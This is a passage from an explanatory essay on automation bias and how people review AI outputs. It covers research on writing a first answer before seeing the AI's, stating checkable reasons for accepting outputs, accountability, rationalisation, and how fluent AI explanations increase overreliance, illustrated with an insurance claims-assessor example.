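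The early and late groups are the most useful comparison for the effect of order, because with 30 minutes each had the chatbot for 10 minutes and worked without it for 20. The early group didn't make up the difference in its time alone. Overall, people who had the chatbot from the start went back to fewer documents while writing and gained very few arguments of their own from the extra time (0.1 to 0.3 on average), while those who began alone gained about two. Zhi and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's first answers fixed which documents and ideas people pursued, which would be a form of anchoring.

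All these people were writing with a model, so they had no finished output to accept or reject. In the researchers' tests, the chatbot also never misrepresented a document. The experiment therefore can't show whether a first answer helps people catch a machine's errors.

Recall is still relevant to reviewers, because they can notice that a summary misstates a document only if they know what the document contains. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout remembered significantly less than those who had no chatbot. People who got access late fell in between, and their recall did not differ significantly from that of either group.

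A machine's output can make a first answer less one-sided. With 30 minutes, people with late access wrote about as many arguments as people with no chatbot, but their essays were significantly less one-sided. Zhi and colleagues compared each late-access writer's draft from just before the chatbot appeared with the final essay. Fifteen of the 48 essays had become more balanced, and eight of these had begun with arguments only against the offer. These eight writers added an average of about two arguments in favour, which had also appeared in the chatbot's replies. A manager who lists points before reading a report should expect the same kind of correction, and should add good points from the report to the list as well as using the list to judge the report.

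The researchers also propose that programming tools could keep a language model locked until the programmer has written a preliminary approach. They did not test this idea, which closely resembles the sketch of a method.

### Originality and learning

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people to list ideas supporting a health claim, for example that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of some illnesses. Half used GPT-4 from the beginning. The other half had to write at least three ideas of their own before they could open it. Those who began alone wrote lists that shared less wording with the model's ideas (a similarity score of 0.65, compared with 0.90). They also produced more ideas (5.6, compared with 3.9), but that difference could be due to chance, and their ideas were not significantly more varied.

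The study's design partly explains the difference in similarity, since one group had to supply three ideas that the model could not have influenced. The study also concerns originality rather than accuracy, because Qin and colleagues told participants not to worry about whether their ideas were factual. But originality matters to a reviewer writing a list of points. If people who start with the model's ideas produce lists that resemble those ideas, a checklist written after reading a report will probably repeat what the report covers, which makes it poor at exposing omissions.

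Research on mathematics practice is less closely related to reviewing. *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 1,200 people on how explanations written by a language model affect learning. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models in academic subjects, the experiment varied whether people tried a practice problem before seeing the answer and whether they got an explanation with it. People who received explanations did better on later test questions than people who saw only the answers, and those who tried the problems first gained the most.

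This result is about what people can do later, not whether they notice that an explanation is wrong. A reviewer can learn a lot from attempting a task first and still approve a bad output. At most, the result suggests that first answers help reviewers keep the skills they need for checking.

### When the machine's text is wrong

*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the habit on text. In the study, 34 employees of a large company answered eight questions on topics such as parental leave and travel rules. Each question came with a company document and an AI-written reply, and participants had to submit a correct reply of their own. Four of the AI's replies were plausible but unsupported by the document. About a third of the participants had to write their own reply to half the questions before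 seeing the AI's, while the rest tried two other forcing functions.

The forcing functions did not significantly reduce the harm from the false replies. Raters scored the final replies on six yes-or-no quality criteria, and the average score was 4.3 when the AI's reply was false and 5.8 when it was correct. Some of that gap may come from the questions themselves, since the false and correct replies answered different ones. Only about a dozen people wrote first, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. There was also little room for improvement, because participants used text from only 13% of the false replies, compared with 92% of the correct ones.

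How some participants handled the false replies may be more useful than the averages. One person first wrote that they didn't have the information, then replaced this with the AI's unsupported instruction to sign up for a new employer's benefits. Others kept both their own answer and the AI's. In one reply about booking hotels for personal travel, a participant told the employee that they could of course use the company credit card, then added that such bookings should go on a personal one.

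A reviewer can easily combine conflicting answers in a text, which an assessor choosing between "pay" and "refuse" can't do. Recording a first answer may help the reviewer notice a conflict, but the reviewer may still leave it unresolved. When a report contradicts a recorded point, the reviewer has to decide which version is right and delete the other.

### Questions about a machine's plan

Before producing a document, some AI tools now show a plan of the steps they will take. Someone who has already sketched a method can compare it more easily with the plan than with the finished work, which is much longer. But people can also approve a plausible plan without much thought.

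Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about a plan would make people more critical. They had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying the minutes of a meeting. They put an error into three of the plans: an incorrect step, a missing step, or irrelevant extra steps. Each error carried over into the draft.

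Participants read the plan and draft and rated how ready they were to use. The researchers then gave them one of four treatments:

- 45 people chose a step in the plan and identified an assumption behind it.
- 50 people chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
- 59 people answered both kinds of question.
- 60 people simply clicked to continue.

Everyone then rated the work again and wrote comments, and the researchers checked whether the comments identified the planted errors. People who looked for assumptions missed the errors less often than people who imagined a step failing (corrected *p* = 0.008). But neither group differed significantly from the people who answered no questions, so this comparison doesn't show that either question helped. Answering both kinds of question didn't significantly reduce missed errors either, although people rated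 the combination the most helpful.

In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, looking for assumptions lowered the odds of accurate comments to 0.45 times those in the group with no questions. The four groups ranked in exactly the reverse order from the simpler analysis, yet Ghosh and colleagues describe the two rankings as consistent. People also did better on the tasks with errors in the second analysis, but worse in the simpler one. The researchers may have accidentally modelled inaccurate comments instead of accurate ones, which would explain these reversals. If so, the adjusted result would favour looking for assumptions. Until someone clears this up, the experiment is weak evidence for either question.

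The questions also came after people had read and rated the output, so the answers were not prior judgements. To make a prior judgement, a reviewer would have to write down the method and its assumptions before opening the plan. For the report on water damage, the manager might write "claims per policy, assuming the records separate new claims from reopened ones". If the plan began by adding up all claims, the manager could see the conflict before reading the report. The manager would still need to check the report, because outside an experiment a draft may not follow its plan.

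## Stating the reason for accepting an output

After comparing an output with their own first answer, a reviewer still has to decide whether to accept it. Before accepting it, the reviewer completes the sentence "I accept this because…" with a reason that a person could check. Suppose the machine recommends paying £2,140 for a ruined floor. The assessor types "because the total matches the flooring invoice" and approves the claim. A colleague could open the invoice to check this. "Because it looks right" doesn't qualify, since it gives a colleague nothing to look up.

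The reason also has to be something the assessor has seen. An assessor who types "because the total matches" without opening the invoice has only guessed. An assessor who can't think of a checkable reason can look for one, or accept the claim knowing that nobody has checked it.

### Reasons about the output and about the source

A reason about the output comes from examining that output, as with the matching invoice. A reason about the source is based on the system's general record or reputation, for example "the machine is right on 90% of claims".

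The machine's record alone may justify acceptance, for example when a claim is small and a proper check would take half an hour. But the record supports every recommendation equally, including the ten in every 100 that are wrong. An assessor with no other reason will accept all 100 and be right on 90, the same result as using the machine without an assessor. Raees and Papangelis use a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference, which they can't do using a reason that applies to all advice.

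Accepting an output because the program is usually right is also justified only if nothing about the case is unusual. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) uses the philosophical idea of a defeater, which is information that removes the justification for a belief. If a claim includes a handwritten invoice that the program can't read, for example, the program's record no longer justifies accepting its output for that claim, but an assessor who doesn't open the attachments won't see the invoice.

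Some reasons are more specific than the machine's overall record but don't address the individual case. Suppose the machine is right on 95% of claims for burst pipes, which make up three quarters of the total, and on 75% of claims for gradual damage, which make up the rest. Overall, it is right 90% of the time. The assessor can use the reason "it is usually right about burst pipes" to decide which type of claim to check first, but not to tell good recommendations from bad ones within a type.

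### How likely the reason would be if the output were wrong

Reasons about the output can be nearly useless too. One example is "The explanation is clear and well written", because a wrong recommendation can be just as clear and well written. The assessor can test any reason by asking how likely they would be to have it if the output were wrong.

A likelihood ratio expresses the answer as a number:

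likelihood ratio = chance of having the reason if the output is right ÷ chance of having it if the output is wrong

Multiplying the odds that the output is right by this ratio gives the new odds. Because the machine is right on 90% of claims, the odds start at 9 to 1. (The figures in the two cases that follow are invented.)

Suppose 95% of correct recommendations and 90% of wrong ones are fluently worded. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so fluent wording raises the odds that a recommendation is right from 9:1 to 9.5:1. That raises the probability from 90% to about 90.5%.

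Now suppose the total matches the invoice in 95% of correct recommendations but only 10% of wrong ones. The ratio is 9.5, the odds become 85.5 to 1, and the chance that the recommendation is right rises to about 98.8%. Both reasons are present in the same share of correct outputs, so the matching total is stronger evidence only because it is usually absent from wrong ones.

The next table applies the test to four reasons. The third is another form of the first habit, judging first. Assuming, as before, that the assessor's errors are independent of the machine's, the assessor's recorded answer agrees with 70% of the machine's correct recommendations and 30% of its wrong ones.

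| Reason | Present if right | Present if wrong | Chance right when present | Chance right when absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine is usually right | 100% | 100% | 90% | – |
| The wording is fluent | 95% | 90% | 90.5% | 82% |
| It matches the assessor's recorded answer | 70% | 30% | 95.5% | 79% |
| The total matches the invoice | 95% | 10% | 98.8% | 33% |

The last column matters most to a reviewer trying to catch errors. When the total doesn't match, the recommendation is probably wrong. In 1,000 claims, checking the total would catch 90 of the machine's 100 errors and raise 45 false alarms, while checking for awkward wording would catch ten errors and raise as many false alarms.

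Few reviewers know figures like these for their own work, and the 10% is especially easy to get wrong because it depends on which mistakes the machine makes. If most of its errors are about whether the policy covers the damage, not how much to pay, the total might match in 80% of wrong recommendations. The same reason would then raise the chance that the recommendation is right from 90% to only about 91.4%. Before relying on a reason, the assessor should therefore name the most likely mistake and ask whether the reason would still be true if the machine had made it.

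A reason is weaker evidence if the assessor went searching for it. Suppose a wrong recommendation has a 10% chance of agreeing with any one detail in the file. An assessor who checks up to ten unrelated details, stopping at the first that agrees, has a 65% chance of finding one. The ratio of 9.5 for the matching total applies only if the assessor had decided to check the total anyway.

Several reasons are stronger than one if they could fail separately. Two independent checks with ratios of 9.5 would raise odds of 9 to 1 to about 812 to 1. But if the total and the date both come from one forged invoice, the second match adds almost nothing.

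### Three ways the habit might work

Stating a reason may help, most simply, by making people notice when they have none. An assessor with a long queue can click "approve" without asking why. An empty box after the word "because" makes the question hard to avoid, and an assessor who keeps typing "it is usually right" can at least see that they have stopped checking.

Explaining may also expose gaps in what a person understands. Michelene Chi and colleagues (1989) recorded students thinking aloud as they studied worked examples in physics. Those who later solved more problems had explained the steps to themselves more often, and had more often noticed when they didn't understand a step. Better students may simply do more of both, so Chi and colleagues (1994) ran an experiment in which they asked some schoolchildren to explain each line of a passage about blood circulation. These children learned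 more than others who read the passage twice.

Chi's students were studying correct material, so any gap they found was in their own understanding. A reviewer who tries to explain a wrong recommendation might discover that a step is missing, or might supply an assumption that makes the recommendation seem sound. A one-line reason is also much less than an explanation, but the assessor could bring it closer to one by including the step from the fact to the decision, as in "because the total matches the invoice, and the policy covers flooring". Writing the second half might prompt the assessor to check the policy.

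The remaining possibility is that people think harder when they expect to answer for a decision. Psychologists call this expectation accountability and have directly studied its effect on automation bias.

### Accountability in simulated flight

Much of this work used a computer task that resembles flying an airliner. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Of the 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map never did.

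Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. They still responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall (88.7, compared with 83.7 for students without it).

These students underestimated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were right when 94% were, yet they followed about two thirds of the wrong ones. They could have checked a better reason, such as "because the gauge is in the red", by glancing at another part of the screen, and that reason was never true when the gauge contradicted the instruction. A rule that made the students look for such a reason could have helped them catch many errors.

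Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) used the same kind of task to test accountability. Students held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of omission and commission. This is probably the best evidence that expecting to justify oneself reduces automation bias. But the participants were students, and the study doesn't isolate the effect of giving a reason, because people who expect questions about their performance may pay more attention to everything.

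The results for professionals are weaker. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports two experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots. In both, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But the experiments did not reliably produce that feeling. *Automation Bias* (Mosier and colleagues) reports that imposing accountability on the pilots had no significant effect on their performance. The difference appeared only in a later comparison between pilots who reported feeling accountable and those who didn't. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more, in which case making a careless pilot accountable might achieve little.

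*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested 52 students on a simulated combat task, searching for targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, but not when they were held accountable. The result is encouraging, although an aid that is wrong 40% of the time reminds people to check far more often than the assessor's machine would.

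### When accountability improves thinking

Outside automation, accountability has had mixed effects. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse. The benefits were clearest when people learned before making a decision that they would have to justify themselves, and when they didn't know what their audience thought.

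The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that people who must justify their judgements often engage in "preemptive self-criticism", meaning that they look for objections a stranger might raise. In an earlier experiment of his, accountable people gave less weight to what they had learned first. This result is appealing for reviewers who see the machine's answer first, but the experiment tested judgements about people, not about machine output.

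People who know what their audience thinks can save effort by agreeing with it, and people who have already decided can put their effort into defending the decision. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers therefore distinguish forms of accountability that encourage self-criticism from those that encourage self-justification in their chapter on intelligence analysts for the National Academies. Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck (2017) that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" make people more self-critical and better able to resist biases.

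*Do the Right Thing* reports a version of this problem among advertising professionals who made predictions with the help of market research. Accountable participants studied the research more closely, and relied more on their own judgement when the research had little bearing on the question. But accountability also made them more confident in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate, and led the creative staff to give the research less weight. An assessor who has to give reasons may likewise become surer of a decision without making a better one.

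These findings imply that it matters who reads the claims assessor's reasons. If the reader is a manager who bought the machine and praises it in meetings, the safest reason to write is one that supports accepting its recommendations. A reader whose views the assessor can't guess would be better. The assessor should also know before opening the file that they will have to give a reason, because being asked for one after clicking "approve" encourages them to defend the decision they have already made.

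### A reason that nobody else reads

It is unclear whether the habit still works for someone who adopts it alone, with no manager or stranger to satisfy. Lerner and Tetlock suggest treating thought as an internalised dialogue. If they are right, writing a reason for oneself might lead a person to imagine a critic, much as writing for a real reader would. The behaviour of the pilots who felt accountable without outside pressure fits this idea but can't establish it.

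Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, came somewhat closer to the solitary case. Earlier experiments had a researcher in the room who acted as an authority figure, which may change how people behave. Wilkins had 40 people share resources with an automated agent in a simulation, with no authority figure present. Half expected an interview afterwards, while the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in their scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, which was the intended measure of accountability. Wilkins called the results "not conclusive". The experiment also did not remove the audience, because the accountable group still expected to face an interviewer.

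A private version may be weaker, because the writer knows exactly what the reader thinks, and accountability tends to produce agreement when the reader's views are known. No one will object to a vague answer, either. But a person who always writes a reason knows in advance that they will have to give one, so the habit meets Lerner and Tetlock's condition about timing without outside help.

The assessor could get some of the effect of an unknown audience by asking a colleague to read a few randomly chosen reasons each week and look up the facts they mention. The assessor's first answers can stay private, which makes them easier to abandon. If a reason said "total matches invoice" and the total didn't match, the colleague would find the error within a minute. The colleague would also notice "seems fine", because it gives no fact to look up.

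### Experiments that ask people for reasons

Few experiments directly test this habit by comparing a group that must write a reason for following AI advice with a group that may accept it without one. Researchers have more often had the machine present questions to the user.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, asked 204 people to judge whether arguments on divisive social topics were logically valid. Some received an AI explanation of what was wrong with an argument. Others received the same kind of information as a question and had to draw the conclusion themselves. People who got questions were better at recognising flawed arguments than people who got explanations or no help.

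Answering a question of this kind is partly like stating a reason, since the person has to find the connection between the evidence and the verdict. But the AI was always correct, so its questions always pointed towards the right answer. The experiment therefore shows that people can reason better when a good adviser questions them, but not that they would catch a bad adviser, whose questions would presumably point the wrong way. The experiment with questions about AI-written plans, described earlier, did include planted errors, and the questions produced no clear benefit.

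Other researchers have proposed similar designs. *Questions* (2025) sets out a taxonomy of questions for a "reflection machine", a system that questions decision-makers instead of recommending an answer. It draws on Socratic questioning and research into explaining AI to its users, and one of its aims is to support the human oversight that the European AI Act requires. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) proposes an interface that prompts people to reflect as they write with AI. Both ideas are reasonable to test, but the proposals are not evidence that people will check output more.

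Some questions from a machine make people check its answers less. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, studied the clarifying questions that chatbots increasingly ask before they answer. Their 180 participants used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds, renting a flat or planning a group dinner. Each person worked through three scenarios, and in two of them the assistant's answer broke a requirement stated in the scenario. For half the participants, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before answering, then followed those preferences in its answer.

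In one scenario, a user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it themselves or hire a professional. It could then follow that preference and still recommend an arrangement that missed the deadline.

People who answered questions spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They felt better understood and more satisfied, but their general trust in the assistant was no higher. They were also more likely to accept an error in the part of the decision that a question had covered than an error elsewhere, apparently because discussing the installation made them less inclined to check the date.

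The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the questions from that of the answers, because the group that answered questions also received recommendations that suited them better. That would make some extra acceptance reasonable, but not acceptance of a lock that arrives too late. These participants could easily have completed the sentence with "because it asked what I wanted and did it", but they could have given that reason just as easily when the recommendation broke a requirement, so its likelihood ratio was about 1.

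Of these 180 people, 143 said they always or often compared options and checked details when they used AI in daily life. In a pilot study, 21 people each saw one answer that broke a stated requirement and one that misreported a source. Six noticed the broken requirement and only one noticed the factual error. Finding the broken requirement meant comparing the answer with a short brief, while finding the factual error meant consulting the source. With so few people the comparison is rough, but it suggests that whether people make a check depends on how much effort it takes.

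Earlier experiments had mostly found that AI explanations didn't stop people from accepting wrong answers. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that they can, without any forcing function, if they make the answer substantially easier to check. A reviewer can apply this by asking the machine for explanations that help them check its answer. If the assessor's program gave the page and line of the invoice behind each total, the assessor could verify "because the total matches" in seconds. If it gave a paragraph defending the total instead, the assessor would have more to read and would still have to find the invoice.

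### Reasons demanded only for overrides

Many review systems require a reason only when the assessor rejects the machine's answer. The assessor can approve a recommendation with one click, but to overrule it they have to choose a category from a menu and write a sentence for the file.

Such a rule makes accepting an output easier than overriding it, even when the evidence is the same. The data annotators described earlier corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and an override form is extra work. The rule also distributes blame unevenly, because an assessor who wrongly overrules the machine leaves a signed argument that a manager can criticise, while one who accepts a wrong recommendation leaves no reasoning in the file. The Decision Lab's *Why do AI systems make responsibility feel like no one's job?* describes a similar pattern in public administration. Officials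 who follow a tool can say that it was validated, and daily routines push them to agree with it to look diligent and efficient, even where the rules require human oversight.

There is a case for the rule, because an assessor who switches at the average rates from the ten pooled datasets introduces about three errors for each one corrected. Suppose an override form discourages half of this assessor's overrides at random:

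| | No form | Override form |
|---|---|---|
| Claims right out of 100 | 78 | 84 |
| Machine errors corrected | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Correct recommendations overruled | 17.8 | 8.9 |

The form raises overall accuracy by six points and halves the number of machine errors that the assessor corrects. Whether this is an improvement depends on why the company has an assessor. If all errors cost the same, the company gains from the form, and would gain even more by accepting every machine output. If the assessor is there to catch rare and expensive errors, the form makes that job harder. The form might work better than calculated if it discourages weak overrides more than strong ones, but an assessor who is tired or afraid of criticism could just as easily drop the strong ones.

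Under the rule, a year of override forms would show where assessors disagreed with the machine and why. The forms would contain nothing about the far larger number of claims the assessors accepted, so a manager couldn't tell whether they had accepted them carefully or just clicked through the queue.

Asking for one short reason for either accepting or overriding an output would remove most of the imbalance. The assessor would write "pay: total matches invoice" or "refuse: invoice predates policy" in the same box. If the software requires reasons only for overrides, a reviewer can restore some balance by privately noting a reason for each acceptance and holding it to the standard the form sets for overrides.

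## When the stated reason is not the real one

Just before five o'clock, the claims assessor approves a payment because the machine is usually right. The form still requires a reason, so the assessor opens the flooring invoice, sees that the total matches, and types "because the total matches the flooring invoice". The statement is true and a colleague could check it, but it played no part in the decision. It is a rationalisation, a reason that someone produces after a decision and that did not lead to it. If people produce such reasons easily, the habit of stating a reason could make the file more convincing without changing their decisions.

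### Having a reason and acting on it

Philosophers distinguish between having a good reason for a belief and holding the belief for that reason. A person whose evidence supports a belief has propositional justification for it, whatever their actual grounds. They have doxastic justification only if they also base the belief on that evidence. After seeing the invoice, the assessor has a good reason to approve the claim, but their approval still rests on the machine's reputation.

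Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a belief to be based on a reason. On the causal account, the reason must have produced the belief or must now sustain it. Keith Lehrer challenged this with the example of a lawyer who believes a client is innocent because tarot cards say so. The lawyer then finds a complicated but sound proof of innocence in the evidence, and admits that it would never have convinced him without the cards. Lehrer held that the lawyer knows the client is innocent. Many philosophers disagree, because the proof does not sustain the lawyer's belief.

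A reviewer can usefully ask whether the assessor would still have approved the claim if the total had not matched the invoice. If so, the invoice made no difference. But if the assessor was already leaning towards approval and would have stopped on seeing a different total, the invoice is now a basis for the decision, even though it was found late.

In his essay "The Bottom Line" (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, imagines two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. A clever arguer hired to promote box B writes "therefore box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page, then fills the space above with favourable evidence. An honest investigator lists all the evidence first and lets it determine the last line. Filling the page did not change how likely the arguer's conclusion was to be true, because the arguments had no influence on what it would be.

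In the invented claims example from earlier, the machine is right on 900 of 1,000 claims, and the total matches the invoice in 95% of its correct recommendations and 10% of its wrong ones. One assessor uses this check to decide. Another accepts every recommendation, writes "total matches" as the reason when it does, and gives a different reason when it doesn't, such as "the photographs show a ruined floor".

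| | Check decides | Reason added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Total matches | 865 accepted, 10 of them wrong | 865 accepted, 10 of them wrong |
| Total doesn't match | 135 held for a closer look, 90 of them wrong | 135 accepted for another reason, 90 of them wrong |

The two assessors leave identical records for 865 claims and differ only in how they handle the other 135. A colleague who looked up the facts in the second assessor's reasons would find them all true, so this kind of spot check can't expose rationalisation. If an assessor's search for a reason never prevents an acceptance, the assessor is probably rationalising, since on these figures the search should prevent one for about one claim in seven.

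The table also shows a limit to Yudkowsky's argument. The second assessor's "total matches" is still good evidence for anyone who reads it, because 98.8% of the claims with that reason are right. An argument written after a decision can still inform a reader who hasn't decided, even though it can't improve the decision already made. Yudkowsky meant his point as a caution to readers about their own thinking, and he warned them not to use it to dismiss arguments they disliked.

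### Whether people know their own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't give the real reason for a judgement, so even an honest assessor may write down the wrong one. They described an experiment in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The pair on the far left was chosen by 12% of shoppers, the next by 17%, the third by 31% and the one on the far right by 40%. The shoppers explained their choices by the knit or the workmanship. Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewer suggested that it had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

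In another experiment, students who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" became more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They said they chose it because it was the best-known brand or because their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people in such cases rely on a general idea of why someone would make that choice, without observing what caused their own. This gives the right answer only when the real cause is also the obvious one.

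Ben Newell and David Shanks criticised this interpretation in a 2014 review of research on unconscious influences, arguing that position may have affected the shoppers only indirectly. If the shoppers examined the stockings from left to right and preferred the latest pair unless it seemed worse, they were right to say that they hadn't chosen by position, and the interviewer had asked about the wrong cause. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts fairly well while solving a problem, but much less well when explaining themselves afterwards. An assessor should therefore write down a reason when it comes up instead of waiting until they fill in the form.

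Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) found a more dramatic failure, which they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time. Even counting people who later claimed they had suspected something, the figure was no more than 26%.

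The rest explained a choice they had not made. Some cited details that only the wrong face had, such as earrings. The researchers found no clear difference in detail, emotion or certainty between these explanations and the ones participants gave for their real choices. How sincere or specific a reason sounds is therefore a poor guide to whether it was the real one.

Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) found the same thing with moral opinions, so the effect is not limited to matters of taste, such as faces, or to photographs that are easy to confuse. They gave 160 people a survey on a clipboard that secretly reversed two of the statements after people had rated them. When participants reread their answers aloud, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of what they had first said. This is uncomfortably close to a reviewer recording "refuse"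 and later defending "pay".

Some of these people may have noticed a change and been too polite to mention it. In a version of the face experiment by Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), participants detected 33% of the swaps under ordinary conditions, but 80% when an interviewer had first helped them describe carefully how they had made the choice. With time and skilled help, people can apparently recover more of their reasons than the original experiments suggested, but an assessor working through a queue won't have that time or help.

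The assessor can check whether the total matches the invoice without introspection, but needs introspection to find out whether the match influenced the decision. It is easier to make sure in advance that it will, by deciding before opening the invoice to withhold approval if the totals differ.

### What explaining does to confidence

A rationalisation could also do harm by making the reviewer more confident. Derek Koehler's *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) reviewed experiments in which explaining why something might be true, or imagining that it was, made people more confident that it was true. In one of the earlier experiments, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and colleagues gave people the case history of a real psychiatric patient and asked them to explain an event in the patient's later life, such as a suicide. People then rated the event as more likely, even though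 the researchers had told them that it was hypothetical and that nobody knew what had really happened.

Koehler argued that people temporarily assume a claim is true in order to explain it. In his account, they interpret the facts to fit the claim, look for more facts that fit, and don't fully return to a neutral position afterwards. An assessor who completes the sentence "I accept this because…" is following the same instructions. Knowing an outcome has a similar effect on how people read evidence, but here assessors produce the effect themselves. Koehler also noted that explaining an alternative could weaken the effect.

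Stating reasons can make some judgements worse. In *Thinking Too Much*, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) asked 49 students to taste five strawberry jams, which experts had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. Their ratings correlated with the experts' ranking at an average of 0.11, compared with 0.55 for students who just tasted and rated. Wilson and Schooler suggested that students who wrote reasons gave too much weight to qualities that were easy to describe.

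The experts' ranking is a questionable standard, since a student who prefers the 24th jam hasn't made a mistake. Still, John McMackin and Paul Slovic (2000) also found that giving reasons made people worse at judging advertisements, which they did by feel, but better at estimating uncertain facts, which they could work out. Deciding whether a policy covers a burst pipe is the second kind of task. Deciding whether a refusal letter sounds cold is closer to judging jam, and a reviewer may do better to note "tone seems right, not analysed" than to invent an analysis.

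### Borrowed reasons

Language models can now provide a reason along with the answer. A reviewer who would have struggled to rationalise accepting it can copy the model's fluent reason. The model can just as easily write an equally fluent reason for the opposite answer.

Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Right, No Matter Why*, used this ability in their experiment by having ChatGPT write arguments for and against each of ten health statements. The 300 participants first rated how true each statement was, from −10 to 10, then saw the AI's verdict and could change their rating. The verdict was wrong for half the statements. One group saw the verdict alone, another saw it with a poor explanation that was vague, irrelevant or supported the other answer, and the third saw it with only one of ChatGPT's plausible arguments.

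| Average over the ten statements | Verdict only | Poor explanation | Plausible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the AI's verdict | 58% | 60% | 69% |
| Changed side, or took a side for the first time | 24% | 25% | 35% |

Poor explanations barely reduced the AI's influence, although 42% of the people who received them complained about the quality of the advice. Plausible explanations increased it. Before seeing any advice, the majority had been right about three of the five statements on which the AI was wrong. The majority stayed right on all three when the AI gave only its verdict, but became wrong on all three when it added plausible explanations. Participants had little reason to be accurate, because nothing depended on their answers, but they had all recorded a first answer, and this didn't stop the plausible explanations from misleading the majority.

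Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested what happens when the reviewer knows something that the machine doesn't. Their 752 participants played hiring managers and predicted whether candidates had been hired. They saw ratings for each candidate's education and experience, and had ten past decisions to guide them. For each candidate, they decided alone, saw an AI's recommendation (from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) and decided again, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision. From the 21st candidate on, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the other ratings. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating.

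One group saw only the AI's recommendation. A second group also saw a short version of its reasoning, and a third saw a longer version with three lines of thought that all led to the same recommendation.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI before receiving the extra rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI after receiving it | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
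| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People who had seen the reasoning used their private knowledge less. The reasoning could not have reflected the personality rating, so it gave them no reason to set that rating aside. Similarly, the machine's account of a claim gives the assessor no reason to disregard a handwritten invoice that the machine can't read. The length of the reasoning made no difference, which suggests that people responded more to the presence of reasoning than to its content.

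The size of the harm is less certain. Displayed reasoning had slightly improved accuracy in the first half, where the AI was the better judge, so part of the smaller gain comes from a higher starting point. The difference for brief reasoning is only just significant (*p* = 0.042). Chen and colleagues argue that their design rules out anchoring because everyone decided before seeing the AI's answer. The design is better evidence that displayed reasoning still influences people who have recorded a first answer. Every group recorded one, so the experiment can't show whether the influence would have been stronger otherwise.

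In August and September 2026, business websites reported that explanations from language models stop people from correctly overriding the models. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026) and Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) both describe a field experiment at MIT Solve, a programme that funds projects with a social purpose. The title and some findings of the paper behind these reports have changed since it first appeared.

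In an early version of this research, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 72 experts and 156 community volunteers screen 48 real entries to a global health competition. Some screeners worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and some also saw its written rationale. The rationale made no difference on objective criteria, where screeners could look up the answer. On subjective criteria, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. Experts were as susceptible to this as volunteers.

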